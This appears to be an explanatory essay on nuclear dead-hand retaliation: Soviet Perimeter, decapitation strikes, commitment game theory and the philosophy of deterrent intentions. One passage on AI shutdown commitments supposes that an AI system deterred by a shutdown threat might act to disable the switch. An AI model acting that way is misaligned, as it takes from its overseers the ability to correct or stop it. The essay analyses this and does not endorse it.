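# Dead-Hand Retaliation: Automatic Threats That Outlast Human Decision-Makers

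## The problem of retaliating after the leadership has been destroyed

A dead-hand system is meant to punish a nuclear attacker even if the attack kills everyone authorized to order retaliation. The name usually refers to Perimeter, a Soviet command system of the 1980s that Russia still operates and that can pass launch orders to missiles after ordinary communications have failed. Both names are imprecise, and *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig 2026) describes a command bunker in the Urals, which journalists have recently investigated, as part of a system that people call the Dead Hand or Perimeter "not quite correctly". Pavel Podvig, who runs the independent Russian Nuclear Forces Project, and others disagree about how much of the launch decision the system leaves to a machine.

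### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that the actor expects to outweigh the gain. In nuclear strategy the usual threat is punishment: the defender threatens to devastate the attacker after a strike, without claiming to be able to stop the incoming missiles. This threat depends on credibility, which is how likely the attacker thinks the defender is to carry it out. Roughly, if an attacker would gain *G* from a strike and expects, with probability *p*, to suffer damage *C* in return, it has reason to hold back when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. Nuclear weapons make *C* so large that even a modest *p* may be enough, but if *p* is zero, the size of the defender's arsenal makes no difference.

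An attacker can lower *p* by destroying the defender's weapons before they can be launched. To guard against this, states build a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. They hide missiles in submarines, bury them in hardened silos or move them around on trucks. The Soviet Union relied heavily on this approach. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) recounts how a high-level commission in the second half of the 1960s recommended that the country ride out an attack and retaliate afterwards. According to one Soviet document he cites, the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought they could still destroy 80 targets on US territory. Planners who reason this way can accept losing most of their missiles, but they still need a way to tell the remaining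 crews to fire.

### How a decapitation strike gets round surviving missiles

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill a country's leaders, or cut their communications, before they can order retaliation. It leaves many of the missiles untouched, but even crews who survive and remain loyal will not launch them without an authentic order, and nobody is left who can send one.

The physicist Ashton Carter (1985), later US secretary of defense, wrote in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* that deterrence presupposes that the attacked nation can get retaliatory orders to its weapons after losing its capital and its normal communications. One alarming possibility then under discussion was that the United States was "a paper tiger", unable to retaliate because an attacker could decapitate its command structure.

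A missile from a submarine just off the US coast could reach the base of the president's emergency command aircraft within 10 minutes of launch, compared with about 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile. The aircraft's crew needed several of those minutes to board, bring the engines up to speed, taxi and take off. According to Carter, even leaders who survived in a bunker would be helpless without displays from the warning sensors, communications terminals, the codes for preparing orders and a trained staff. US law and procedure provided successors if the president died, but a successor would have to learn that they had succeeded, establish their right to command and find a working link to the forces. An attacker can therefore achieve the same effect as killing the leaders by isolating them.

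Carter illustrated the fragility of the chain by imagining a limited Soviet attack, a matching US reply and a Soviet decision to stop. He broke the exchange into eight steps, such as sensing the attack, interpreting it and getting orders through, and gave each step a 10 percent chance of going wrong. The probability that retaliatory orders reach US forces as intended is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and the probability that the whole exchange goes as strategic doctrine predicts is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Carter noted that the 10 percent is arbitrary, so these results don't estimate the odds in a real war, but they show that a chain can be unreliable even when each link seems reliable. An enemy who attacked the links would presumably make each of them much less than 90 percent reliable.

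The Soviet procedure had its own weak point. After an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call that analysts believe had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. As Podvig describes it, these leaders could then put the launch system into working order, but the command would normally wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory before launching. Waiting guarded against false alarms, but the first warheads to land might kill the leaders before they could order a launch.

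An attacker has one reason to spare the other side's leaders, because they may be needed to help end the war. Carter asked who would be available to do this if the United States had eliminated the Soviet leadership. That question ought to worry an attacker who expects the war to continue. It matters much less to one who believes that a decapitation strike will prevent any retaliation, which is the kind of attacker a dead hand is meant to deter.

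### Four remedies

Governments have four broad ways of dealing with the problem:

- Protect the leaders, or at least somebody with the authority to give the order.
- Launch before the enemy's warheads land, while the leaders can still decide.
- Give subordinates authority in advance to launch if they cannot reach their leaders, which specialists call predelegation.
- Hand the decision to a machine, which launches when its sensors indicate both an attack and the loss of command.

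Protection is the least controversial solution and probably the most expensive. From 1961, the US Air Force kept at least one command aircraft in the air at all times, with a general on board. An aircraft in flight was then almost impossible to target, but it had to refuel, and in a war it would have flown through radioactive clouds and dust. Russia has built underground instead. Its military bought enough steel for three Eiffel towers between 2018 and 2024 for a single command bunker under a mountain, according to *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), an investigation by the Danish media organisation Danwatch.

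Launching before the attack arrives removes the need to survive it, but makes retaliation depend entirely on the warning system. Carter judged that this would require near-perfect confidence in the sensors, qualified leaders available when the attack came and rapid transmission of the order. The Soviet Union considered early launch in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because its radars could not detect missiles early enough for its leaders to decide. Since 2020, however, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for nuclear use. Podvig cautions that this may be a declaration meant to complicate an attacker's calculations, and that Russia does not necessarily prefer early launch.

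Predelegation exposes a conflict present in all nuclear command. Military forces must exercise both what Carter calls negative control ("Do not shoot until told") and positive control ("But respond reliably to authentic orders"). Each officer given authority in advance makes retaliation more certain, but is also another person who could start a war through error or insubordination. *NC3 AND CRISIS INSTABILITY*, a paper on nuclear command, control and communications, argues more generally that vulnerable states' efforts to protect their arsenals could set off an arms race, or even an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war.

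A machine appears to avoid several of these difficulties. It can work without a living president, it can wait for the warheads to land, and it has no ambitions. But it depends on sensors, as an early launch does, and it removes the person who might notice that the sensors are wrong. States can also combine these remedies. Perimeter, for example, uses both a protected command post and authority that the leaders grant in advance.

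### From human decision to automatic launch

The term "automatic" is imprecise, because machines can take over some parts of a launch and leave others to people. At one end of the range, a person weighs the evidence and orders the launch, and the equipment only transmits the order. The United States, for example, once kept command rockets, missiles that carried a transmitter and broadcast launch orders in flight. TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* points out that somebody still had to make an active decision to use them.

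The two remaining positions, automated and automatic, have confusingly similar names. *Денят на Страшния съд* ("Judgment Day"), a Bulgarian news report on the Urals bunker, clearly distinguishes them. In automated mode, machines can do much of the work, but an operator has to confirm the decision at some stage. In automatic mode, the sequence runs to its end without anyone's approval, provided somebody has put the system into that mode beforehand.

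| Arrangement | What the machines do | What a person does during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full human decision | Carry warnings and orders | Judges the evidence, decides and sends the order |
| Automated mode | Gather data, prepare and transmit orders | Makes the final launch decision |
| Automatic mode | Gather data, check it against set conditions and launch | Nothing, because the human decision came earlier, when someone switched the mode on |

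Most disputes about Perimeter concern the last two rows. In September 2026, several media organisations reported that Russia had revived the Dead Hand, based partly on a statement by a retired major general, V.G. Khalin. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), Khalin had written that the bunker had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". In *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (2026), the Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky relayed a claim by one of Perimeter's developers that the modernised system can do without the final human decision once somebody has activated the right mode. The Insider reports that Podvig considers Perimeter a backup communications channel whose rockets launch only on a human order.

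These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because equipment may be capable of launching by itself even if no one has ever set it to do so. Podvig reads the Soviet documents as showing that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but that the command system never operated in it. That finding covers only the Soviet period, so it cannot rule out a capability that Russia added later.

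Automated mode is also a blurry category. The person who confirms the launch might be a senior commander with wide discretion, or a duty officer with instructions to confirm as soon as certain conditions hold. The duty officer is a useful extra check against false alarms, but may exercise very little judgement. Podvig writes that it is "unknown" how much freedom the operators of the Soviet reserve command post would have had.

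### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

A dead hand is a kind of dead man's switch, a device that acts when its operator stops responding and is usually thought of as a safety measure. On a train, the driver keeps a handle or pedal pressed down. If the driver collapses and lets go, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. This design is fail-safe, meaning that loss of control leads to a harmless state. US bombers in Carter's time also followed a fail-safe rule. On warning, they would take off, fly north and circle, then return home if no order reached them.

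A dead hand is fail-deadly rather than fail-safe, because the silence of the person in charge triggers the destructive action. The US Strategic Air Command built a small-scale version into some of its bombers. Once the crew had armed it, the device would detonate the bombs on board if the aircraft sank below a set altitude, on the assumption that the enemy had shot it down. The full-scale version controls a country's surviving missiles instead of the bombs on one aircraft.

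Either kind of switch can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to act when it should, as happened near Sydney in 2003, when a train driver died of a heart attack and his slumped body held the pedal down. It can also trigger falsely, which in the nuclear case means carrying out the threatened action when the act it punishes has not occurred. Railway engineers can make the switch sensitive because an unnecessary stop delays the train by only a few minutes. Many modern trains sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake if the driver does not respond. Designers of a nuclear system cannot accept false triggers so readily. According to Podvig, Soviet engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as probable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The natural way to approach that target is to require more confirmation before anything fires, but each added condition is another way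 for the system to fail to respond after a real attack.

A shutdown commitment is an arrangement made in advance to cut off AI systems if stated conditions occur or human approval lapses. It would resemble a train's automatic brake more than an automatic missile launch, because a false trigger would cause an outage, which people can usually repair. The outage could still do real harm if hospitals or power grids had come to rely on those systems. Unlike the brake, a shutdown could also serve as a deterrent, but only against an AI system whose behaviour responds to the prospect of being switched off, and such a system might also act to disable the switch.

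The case for automatic threats depends first on whether opponents find a threat more believable once no human can withdraw it. It also depends on the historical record, including whether any state ever adopted a fully automatic system or only considered one, and how often the warning equipment that would feed such a system has misfired. Even if the reasoning holds for missiles and rival governments, it is still unclear whether it applies to AI, where the threat is to shut down the machine.

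## Theory of the automatic threat and the conditions under which it deters

### The retaliation game

Game theorists analyse threats by setting out each side's moves in order and giving each outcome a value. In the simplest model of nuclear retaliation, the attacker first strikes or holds back. If it strikes, the victim retaliates or does nothing, and the game ends. The values below are invented and in arbitrary units.

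| Outcome | Value to the attacker | Value to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| No strike | 0 | 0 |
| Strike, no retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Strike, then retaliation | −190 | −105 |

Retaliating leaves the victim slightly worse off than doing nothing, because it does not bring back the dead, adds to the fallout and may provoke another attack.

Game theorists solve this game by backward induction, which means starting with the last move and working back. After a strike, the victim would get −105 by retaliating and −100 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. The attacker can predict this, so it expects +10 from striking and 0 from holding back, and it strikes. The damage the victim could inflict does not affect the attacker's decision, because the victim will not choose to inflict it.

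Now suppose that before the game begins, the victim connects its missiles to a device that fires whenever a strike lands, so it no longer has a second move. The attacker would get −190 from striking and 0 from holding back, so it holds back. The victim ends up with 0 instead of −100, only because it gave up an option. A commitment device is an arrangement that removes or penalises one's own later option to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) apply this idea to modern automation. A computer will carry out a ruinous launch unless its programmers have built in some way of weighing the consequences, so a leader who hands over the decision can credibly make a threat that would not be believed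 coming from a person.

The result depends on the 5 units that the victim loses by retaliating, and the philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, thought that no real leader could be sure of that loss. A president who survived a large attack would know that many bombs had exploded and roughly where some of them had landed, but much less about how many people were still alive or how many missiles the enemy had left. He would have to decide whether to counterattack without knowing whether doing so might destroy some of those missiles, stop the war, or be useless slaughter. If Lewis is right, an attacker can't count on the victim doing nothing, because backward induction rules out retaliation only if the victim is certain that revenge is useless and acts on that certainty.

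### How likely retaliation has to be

An attacker who can't be certain either way has to work with a probability. Let *G* be its gain from an unanswered strike, *L* its net loss if the victim answers, and *p* the probability that it assigns to retaliation. If holding back is worth 0, a strike is worth, on average:

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

The threat deters when this figure is negative, which happens when:

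*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The rule of thumb that *p* × *C* must exceed *G* is equivalent, because the gross damage *C* equals the net loss *L* plus the gain *G* that the damage wipes out.

In the table, *G* is 10 and *L* is 190, so the threshold is 10/200, or 5 percent. An attacker who puts the chance of retaliation at 4 percent expects to gain 2 units on average from a strike, while one who puts it at 6 percent expects to lose 2.

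Automation therefore adds deterrence only where the chance of human retaliation would fall below the threshold. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that people will retaliate, so a strike would cost it 50 units on average. A machine that raised the chance to 95 percent would increase the expected cost to 180 units, but the attacker was already deterred. The victim would have taken on the machine's risks without gaining any deterrence against this attacker.

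The human figure depends on willingness and ability. On willingness, Schelling noted in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats are persuasive on their own. People believed Churchill when he said that the British would fight on the beaches, without needing to know whether he had calculated that this was the best policy. A threat to avenge a nuclear attack on one's own cities is probably persuasive in the same way, but a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's cities is much harder to believe.

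A decapitation strike instead reduces the victim's ability to retaliate. Suppose the attacker believes that the victim's surviving commanders would be 80 percent likely to order retaliation but have only a 5 percent chance of getting the order through. The probability of retaliation is then 4 percent, just under the threshold. A machine that launched by itself would restore deterrence, but so would a sturdier radio link to the same commanders. The formula therefore supports countering decapitation, but it does not settle whether doing so should include removing the human decision.

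Lewis doubted that the United States was near the threshold. He pointed out that its arsenal in the late 1940s was tiny by 1984 standards, yet Americans had thought it enough to deter Stalin. He may have worried too little about whether communications would survive, which concerned Carter at the same time. The threshold also depends on the attacker's motives. If the gain from an unanswered strike were 190 instead of 10, the attacker would hold back only if it thought retaliation more likely than not. An attacker who does not care about consequences has no threshold, so no machine can deter it.

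### Intending to do what would be irrational

Sincerely resolving to retaliate would be simpler for leaders than automating the threat, but philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether a rational person can do that.

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and the threatened harm is no greater than the harm it would prevent. But the nation knows that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might finish off the human race. Kavka argues that in this case it is right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. Although an intention usually matters only because of the act it leads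 to, a deterrent intention has an effect of its own, and if it succeeds the act never takes place.

He then argued that a rational and moral person could not form such an intention, even if they wanted to. Intending to do something requires a disposition to act that fits one's own view of the reasons, so a pledge is not enough, and this person believes that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive. They would first have to change themselves, perhaps through re-education, into somebody who valued revenge over innocent lives. Kavka called this self-corruption and thought that it could be a duty. He also mentioned an easier option, passing control to a "retaliation-agent", such as a person with a known appetite for punishment or a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

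The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view in 1984, arguing that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to carry it out, even when the act would make no sense on its own. Lewis sided with Kavka. He replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, and that one can consistently approve of one and condemn the other. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) agreed with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

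Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence. He applied his new account of rational choice to a puzzle of Kavka's. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. By morning you have either been paid or not, so drinking gains you nothing. Kavka thought a rational person would not drink and therefore could not form the intention. Gauthier thought a rational person would drink, because forming the intention and keeping to it brings a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than never having formed it.

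On Gauthier's account, carrying out a failed threat is irrational because it leaves the person who made it worse off than if they had never made it. He allowed an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money on one occasion and still come out ahead over the years. But he excluded what he called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person making it, because no earlier success could make up for the disaster. A rational agent who understands this cannot sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, and all-out nuclear retaliation looks like a clear example of one.

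Gauthier's discussion of the toxin puzzle includes a device that works much like a dead hand. He suggested that, to win the million, you could have somebody tie you to a couch before midnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. Even people who think it mad to drink the toxin voluntarily would agree that the money was worth a bad night on the couch. Gauthier used this to argue for simply deciding to drink the toxin, which achieves the same result with less trouble. His conclusion about apocalyptic threats weakens that argument in the nuclear case. If a rational leader can't decide in advance to retaliate, only an automatic mechanism can commit them to it.

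Kavka and the later Gauthier thus give a better case for automation than Gauthier's original position did, provided that nobody can disable the device. A leader who can still switch it off after the first explosions faces the same choice as a leader without one, with the same reasons not to retaliate. An attacker who knows this will assume that retaliation still depends on a human decision.

### Killing after deterrence has failed

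Even if an automatic threat is rational, there is a moral objection to carrying it out. Kroon writes in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that retaliation inflicts enormous harm "for no useful purpose since it comes only after deterrence has failed". Lewis added that vengeance against the Soviet Union's rulers would mostly kill their victims, since the population had little say in what the rulers did and lived in fear of them.

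Many critics object to the threat of retaliation as well as the act. They argue that nuclear deterrence requires a conditional intention to do something immoral, and so is immoral even if it works and no one ever fires a weapon. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls this the most familiar moral argument against nuclear deterrence. He opposes nuclear deterrence but does not accept this argument. Kavka's paradox is one reason to doubt it, since it suggests that the rule against intending wrongful acts does not hold for intentions formed only to prevent the situation in which they would be carried out.

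Automatic retaliation changes the moral objection to deterrence but doesn't remove it. Nobody has to intend to massacre civilians, and no good person has to corrupt themselves to make the threat believable. Lewis lists it among the ways to deter without any such intention. But the builders have still arranged the massacre in advance. Kavka distinguishes between deliberately risking a killing, like a driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger, and risking a deliberate killing, like a youth who joins a violent gang. The builder of a dead hand resembles the driver in leaving the outcome to events, but any deaths would result from the equipment working as designed rather than from an accident.

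Automation also rules out one of the more defensible justifications for nuclear weapons, that certain uses might be legitimate. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, accepts that such uses are imaginable, for instance against incoming missiles or submarines. Lewis thought that US commanders should intend to counterattack only if, and only as far as, it would do some good, and that this was frightening enough to deter anybody. Commanders can follow that rule only if they can look at what has happened and decide not to fire, but a fully automatic system fires whether or not any good can come of it.

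### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the extreme case of an automatic threat in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In a passage that Air Force Magazine excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he supposed that for $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its builders might bury it thousands of feet underground to protect it. A computer would monitor hundreds of sensors around the country and set the device off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on US territory. Kahn used the idea to criticise people who treated nuclear war as automatic and total, and was not proposing to build the device.

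According to a summary by the Hudson Institute, a think tank that Kahn co-founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. Few things could be more frightening or inexorable than the doomsday machine, and even $10 billion might seem cheap to a government that could then neglect its other defences. Accidents are a more serious problem, but Kahn set aside coding errors as "an important technical consideration" before calling the machine an apparently ideal deterrent to a direct attack. He ruled it out because it was not controllable. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and do so too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene.

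He also objected to a version without the computer, because it would give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He did not believe that Western governments would spend billions of dollars on such a machine. He thought most decision-makers would rather accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. He had once worried that some colonel might draw up a formal requirement for the machine, and was surprised to find that everybody rejected the idea.

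The threshold formula supports Kahn's judgement. In the worked example, a 6 percent chance of ordinary retaliation is enough to make the expected loss from a strike exceed the expected gain. The doomsday machine maximizes both the probability of retaliation and the size of the loss. This adds little deterrence against an attacker who already has good reason to hold back, and it makes the outcome far worse if a strike happens anyway.

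Kahn also described a less extreme device, the Homicide Pact Machine, which ensures that if one side attacks, each destroys the other. A dead hand connected to a country's surviving missiles is closer to this than to the doomsday machine, because it targets the attacker and its builders do not die from their own weapons. Kahn thought the distinction mattered a good deal to practical people, who "prefer being killed by the other side". He considered the homicide pact especially dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

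### Commitment and chance

Schelling studied two easily confused ways of making an otherwise unbelievable threat work. One is commitment, in which the threatener arranges for a particular act by the adversary to bring a particular response. The adversary then has the last real choice. In the retaliation game, the ideal device makes retaliation certain after a strike and impossible otherwise.

The alternative is "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", the title of a chapter in Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1980 edition). Schwartz and Horowitz illustrate it with Schelling's example of two mountaineers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe him, since both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. The threat works if staying there is more dangerous than giving in, even if his companion doesn't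 believe he would ever choose to fall.

Both climbers bear this risk, and disaster can strike even if neither does anything further, whereas a commitment that works perfectly is harmless until somebody crosses the line. But the climber can adjust the danger gradually and step back once he gets what he wants, which someone who has made an irrevocable commitment cannot do.

Because the attacker's threshold can be so low, a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter. In the worked example, if a device had a 10 percent chance of firing in response to a strike, an attacker who struck would lose 10 units on average, so the device deters. If the attacker struck anyway, there is a 90 percent chance that the device would not fire, sparing people on the attacker's side who would otherwise have died. The drawback is a thin margin for error. An attacker who valued success at 30 units instead of 10 would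 have a threshold of nearly 14 percent and would strike. Schelling rejected the idea that a trip wire either works or doesn't, and wrote instead of "a more complicated range of probabilities".

Real dead hands mix the two methods. The designers may intend a pure commitment, but sensors and software can fail, so the device also adds an unintended risk. If leaders switch it on only during a crisis, doing so itself raises the risk of war. Schwartz and Horowitz have tested whether legislators and the public find automated threats of this kind more credible. They argue that a leader might gain from using one to coerce an opponent as well as to prevent an attack.

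### The conditions for deterrence

An automatic threat, whether to launch missiles or to shut down an AI system, deters only if the adversary knows about the device, believes that it works and cannot disable it. The adversary must also know what triggers the device, and be safe if it complies.

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows what happens when the adversary doesn't know about an automatic threat. A deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union without authority. Only then does the Soviet ambassador tell the US president that the Soviets have a doomsday machine, which will destroy all life on the Earth's surface if a bomb lands. They had planned to announce it the following Monday. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, objects that the machine is pointless if the Soviets keep it secret. One damaged bomber, which the Americans can't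 recall, gets through and sets the machine off.

In the formula, the probability of retaliation is the attacker's own estimate, which a secret device does not change. The owner therefore risks a false trigger without gaining any deterrence. (The Soviet Union's secrecy about Perimeter raises the same puzzle.) An earlier announcement would have given the Americans in the film good reason to watch their generals more closely. It might not have stopped this general, though, and once the bombers are on their way, the president wants to comply but can't. The machine detects an explosion and cannot take into account that the attack was a mistake.

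An attacker can be deterred without being confident that the device exists. Suppose the device would retaliate with a probability of 90 percent, people alone would do so with a probability of 1 percent, and a 5 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker. The attacker will then hold back if it thinks there is a 4.5 percent chance that the device exists, because 0.045 × 90 percent plus 0.955 × 1 percent is about 5 percent. A plausible rumour might be enough. A government can therefore get much of the benefit by claiming to have a device and never switching it on, and attackers know this. Too many empty claims, or an attacker who stands to gain more, would raise the required level of belief.

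Showing in detail how a device works would help prove that it is real, but it would also tell an attacker which sensors, cables and radio links to destroy. Kahn put his machine deep underground and gave it hundreds of sensors for this reason. Protection does not have to be perfect. If the device is 90 percent reliable when left alone, an attacker who is deterred by a 5 percent chance of retaliation would need to be more than 94 percent confident of disabling it. But an attacker would presumably attempt a decapitation strike only with that much confidence, so these are the attackers designers have to worry about. Making the system hard for an enemy to disable also tends to make it hard for its owner to stop.

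The adversary must also know what will trigger retaliation. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that it has to understand which behaviour will bring violence and which will cause the other side to withhold it. But a clear trigger also shows an attacker how far it can go. *On Thermonuclear War* sets the trigger at five explosions, which might suggest to a cold-blooded attacker that four are safe. *Credible Commitments* describes the general problem as salami tactics, in which an opponent takes steps that are each too small to activate the threatened response. A vague trigger makes such tactics harder but increases the chance that somebody sets it off unintentionally. Automation makes the dilemma harder, since the programmers have to specify an exact condition even if their government keeps it secret.

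The most neglected condition is that the adversary must be safe if it complies. Schelling said that the pain has to appear "contingent on his behavior", so a threat needs to come with an assurance, even an unspoken one. The simple formula takes this for granted by giving restraint a value of 0. Let *q* be the probability that the adversary suffers the same loss *L* even if it holds back, because the device misfires or because its owner attacks first. Holding back is now worth −*q* × *L*, and the threshold becomes:

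*p* > (*G* + *q* × *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

If *q* is 50 percent in the worked example, the threshold rises from 5 percent to 52.5 percent. An adversary that expects to be destroyed anyway has little to lose by striking, particularly if it hopes to disable the device. The same problem arises when a third country attacks. As Kahn described it, his computer counts explosions without identifying who caused them, so the Soviet Union could have obeyed every rule and still been destroyed because of another country's attack.

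### When both sides commit

The retaliation game has one potential attacker and one potential victim, but each nuclear rival is both. If each installs a device that fires only when bombs land on its own territory, the two commitments are compatible, since neither side gains by striking and both can hold back indefinitely. But if one device fires by mistake, its missiles land on the other country, where the second device correctly detects an attack and fires back. If only the first country had a device, the leaders of the country hit by mistake could still accept the loss and end the exchange, but a second device removes that choice. Two independent devices also make a mistake more likely. If each had a 1 percent chance of misfiring in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 1.99 percent.

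Commitments that go beyond self-defence may be incompatible from the start. Kahn illustrated this with the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, a doomsday machine that would blow up the world in response to lesser offences. The United States would write a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do, and program the machine's computer to detect violations. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. Kahn expected the first paragraph of each code to forbid the opponent from building a doomsday machine, so the two countries might be unable to obey both codes.

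Strategists often compare an automatic threat to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other can now avoid a crash. If both do so at the same moment, they both die. Suppose the winner gains 10 units and the loser loses 10, each driver loses 190 in a crash, and both get 0 if neither commits. If *s* is the probability that the other driver commits, committing is worth 10 − 200*s* on average, and waiting is worth −10*s*. Committing is therefore better only if *s* is below 10/190, or about 5.3 percent.

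In a game of chicken, a driver can be confident of committing first only by watching the other car. Governments that build their devices in secret can't watch each other, and each may think it is committing first. Publicity helps, but announcing a device before it is ready gives the rival a reason to hurry, or even to attack while it still can. Kahn thought many people would consider building a doomsday machine the most provocative act short of an attack, and some would consider it more provocative than an attack.

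## What archives and developers say about the Soviet Perimeter system

### The fear of decapitation

Perimeter grew out of the Soviet decision to ride out a nuclear attack, which made retaliation depend on getting an order to the surviving crews. Engineers had started work in 1967 on Signal, a system that gave headquarters 30 prepared orders to send to missile units. In 1974 the Ministry of Defence ordered development of a command rocket.

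Accounts of Perimeter often begin with events several years later, such as the two David E. Hoffman described in a 2009 interview with Daily Kos. Hoffman is a former Moscow bureau chief of the *Washington Post*, and his book *The Dead Hand* draws on internal Soviet records. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed PD-59, a secret directive on nuclear war that made the Soviet leadership a target, and Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Moscow would find out. NATO then stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin feared they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Hoffman found that in the third quarter of 1983 the Soviet Military Industrial Commission held about twenty meetings on the Pershings and none on President Reagan's new missile defence programme.

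These events help to explain why the project seemed urgent by the time it was ready, but they came too late to have prompted the decision taken in 1974. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on Hoffman's website, traces the fear itself back to Leonid Brezhnev's time in power, which began in 1964. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded study that drew on interviews with former Soviet officials, records similar testimony from General Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He said he had firmly believed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s that the United States was willing and able to strike first.

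The leaders themselves were a further weakness, which a deeper bunker would not fix. Soviet procedure relied on Brezhnev to judge a warning within ten minutes. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) includes a Soviet general's memory of a command exercise in 1972. Officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked Brezhnev to press a button. He trembled and asked the defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise". According to the Pentagon study, a massive stroke in January 1976 left him in a state of total inactivity.

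### The command rocket and the test of November 1984

The Yuzhnoye design bureau built the command rocket from the MR UR-100, an intercontinental missile that NATO called the SS-17. It carried a radio unit of about 1.4 tonnes instead of nuclear warheads. A design bureau at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute had developed the unit to work despite nuclear explosions and enemy jamming. Flight tests began in 1979. Six of the seven launches up to 1986 succeeded, and the other was a partial success. Engineers also converted the Pioneer, a mobile missile that NATO called the SS-20, into a command rocket.

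On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an unremarkable test. Nine years later, Bruce Blair explained how the launches were connected in the *New York Times* article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, had sent a message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to an SS-20 command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. When the rocket came within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan, it relayed the order, and one SS-18 left its silo and headed for a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

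The exercise showed that headquarters could relay an order to a silo through a rocket, and that a missile would respond. It is weaker evidence about who or what would decide to send the order in a war. The General Staff started the exercise, and Blair does not say whether simulated explosions, a broken link or an officer following a script prompted the radio station to act. Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985, about two months after the exercise.

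### From authorisation to launch

One of the fuller public descriptions of the procedure is *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001. According to a note in the chapter, there was "almost no information" about Russian command and control, so the description is a reconstruction from a few published reports. They include work by Blair and by Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped to build Perimeter. With the additions in Podvig's more recent paper, the sequence runs as follows:

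1. In a crisis, or after an alarm from the early-warning system, the supreme commander (in Soviet times the general secretary) issues a preliminary command. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command connects it. It launches nothing, so leaders can issue it before they are sure that an attack is under way.
2. Probably at the same time, the supreme commander authorises the central command post, or a reserve one, to order retaliation later without a direct command from him.
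3. Equipment checks whether the command post can still reach the supreme commander. A reserve post must also establish that the General Staff's central command post has been lost.
4. Detectors look for seismic shocks and other effects of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. If contact has gone and explosions have occurred, the command post can issue a launch order with its own authorising codes.
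6. Perimeter's command post receives the order and launches the command rockets, which broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
7. Missiles in silos receive the signal and launch without any action by the crews at their regimental command post, who may be dead. Submarines and bombers can probably receive it as well, either directly or through relay stations.

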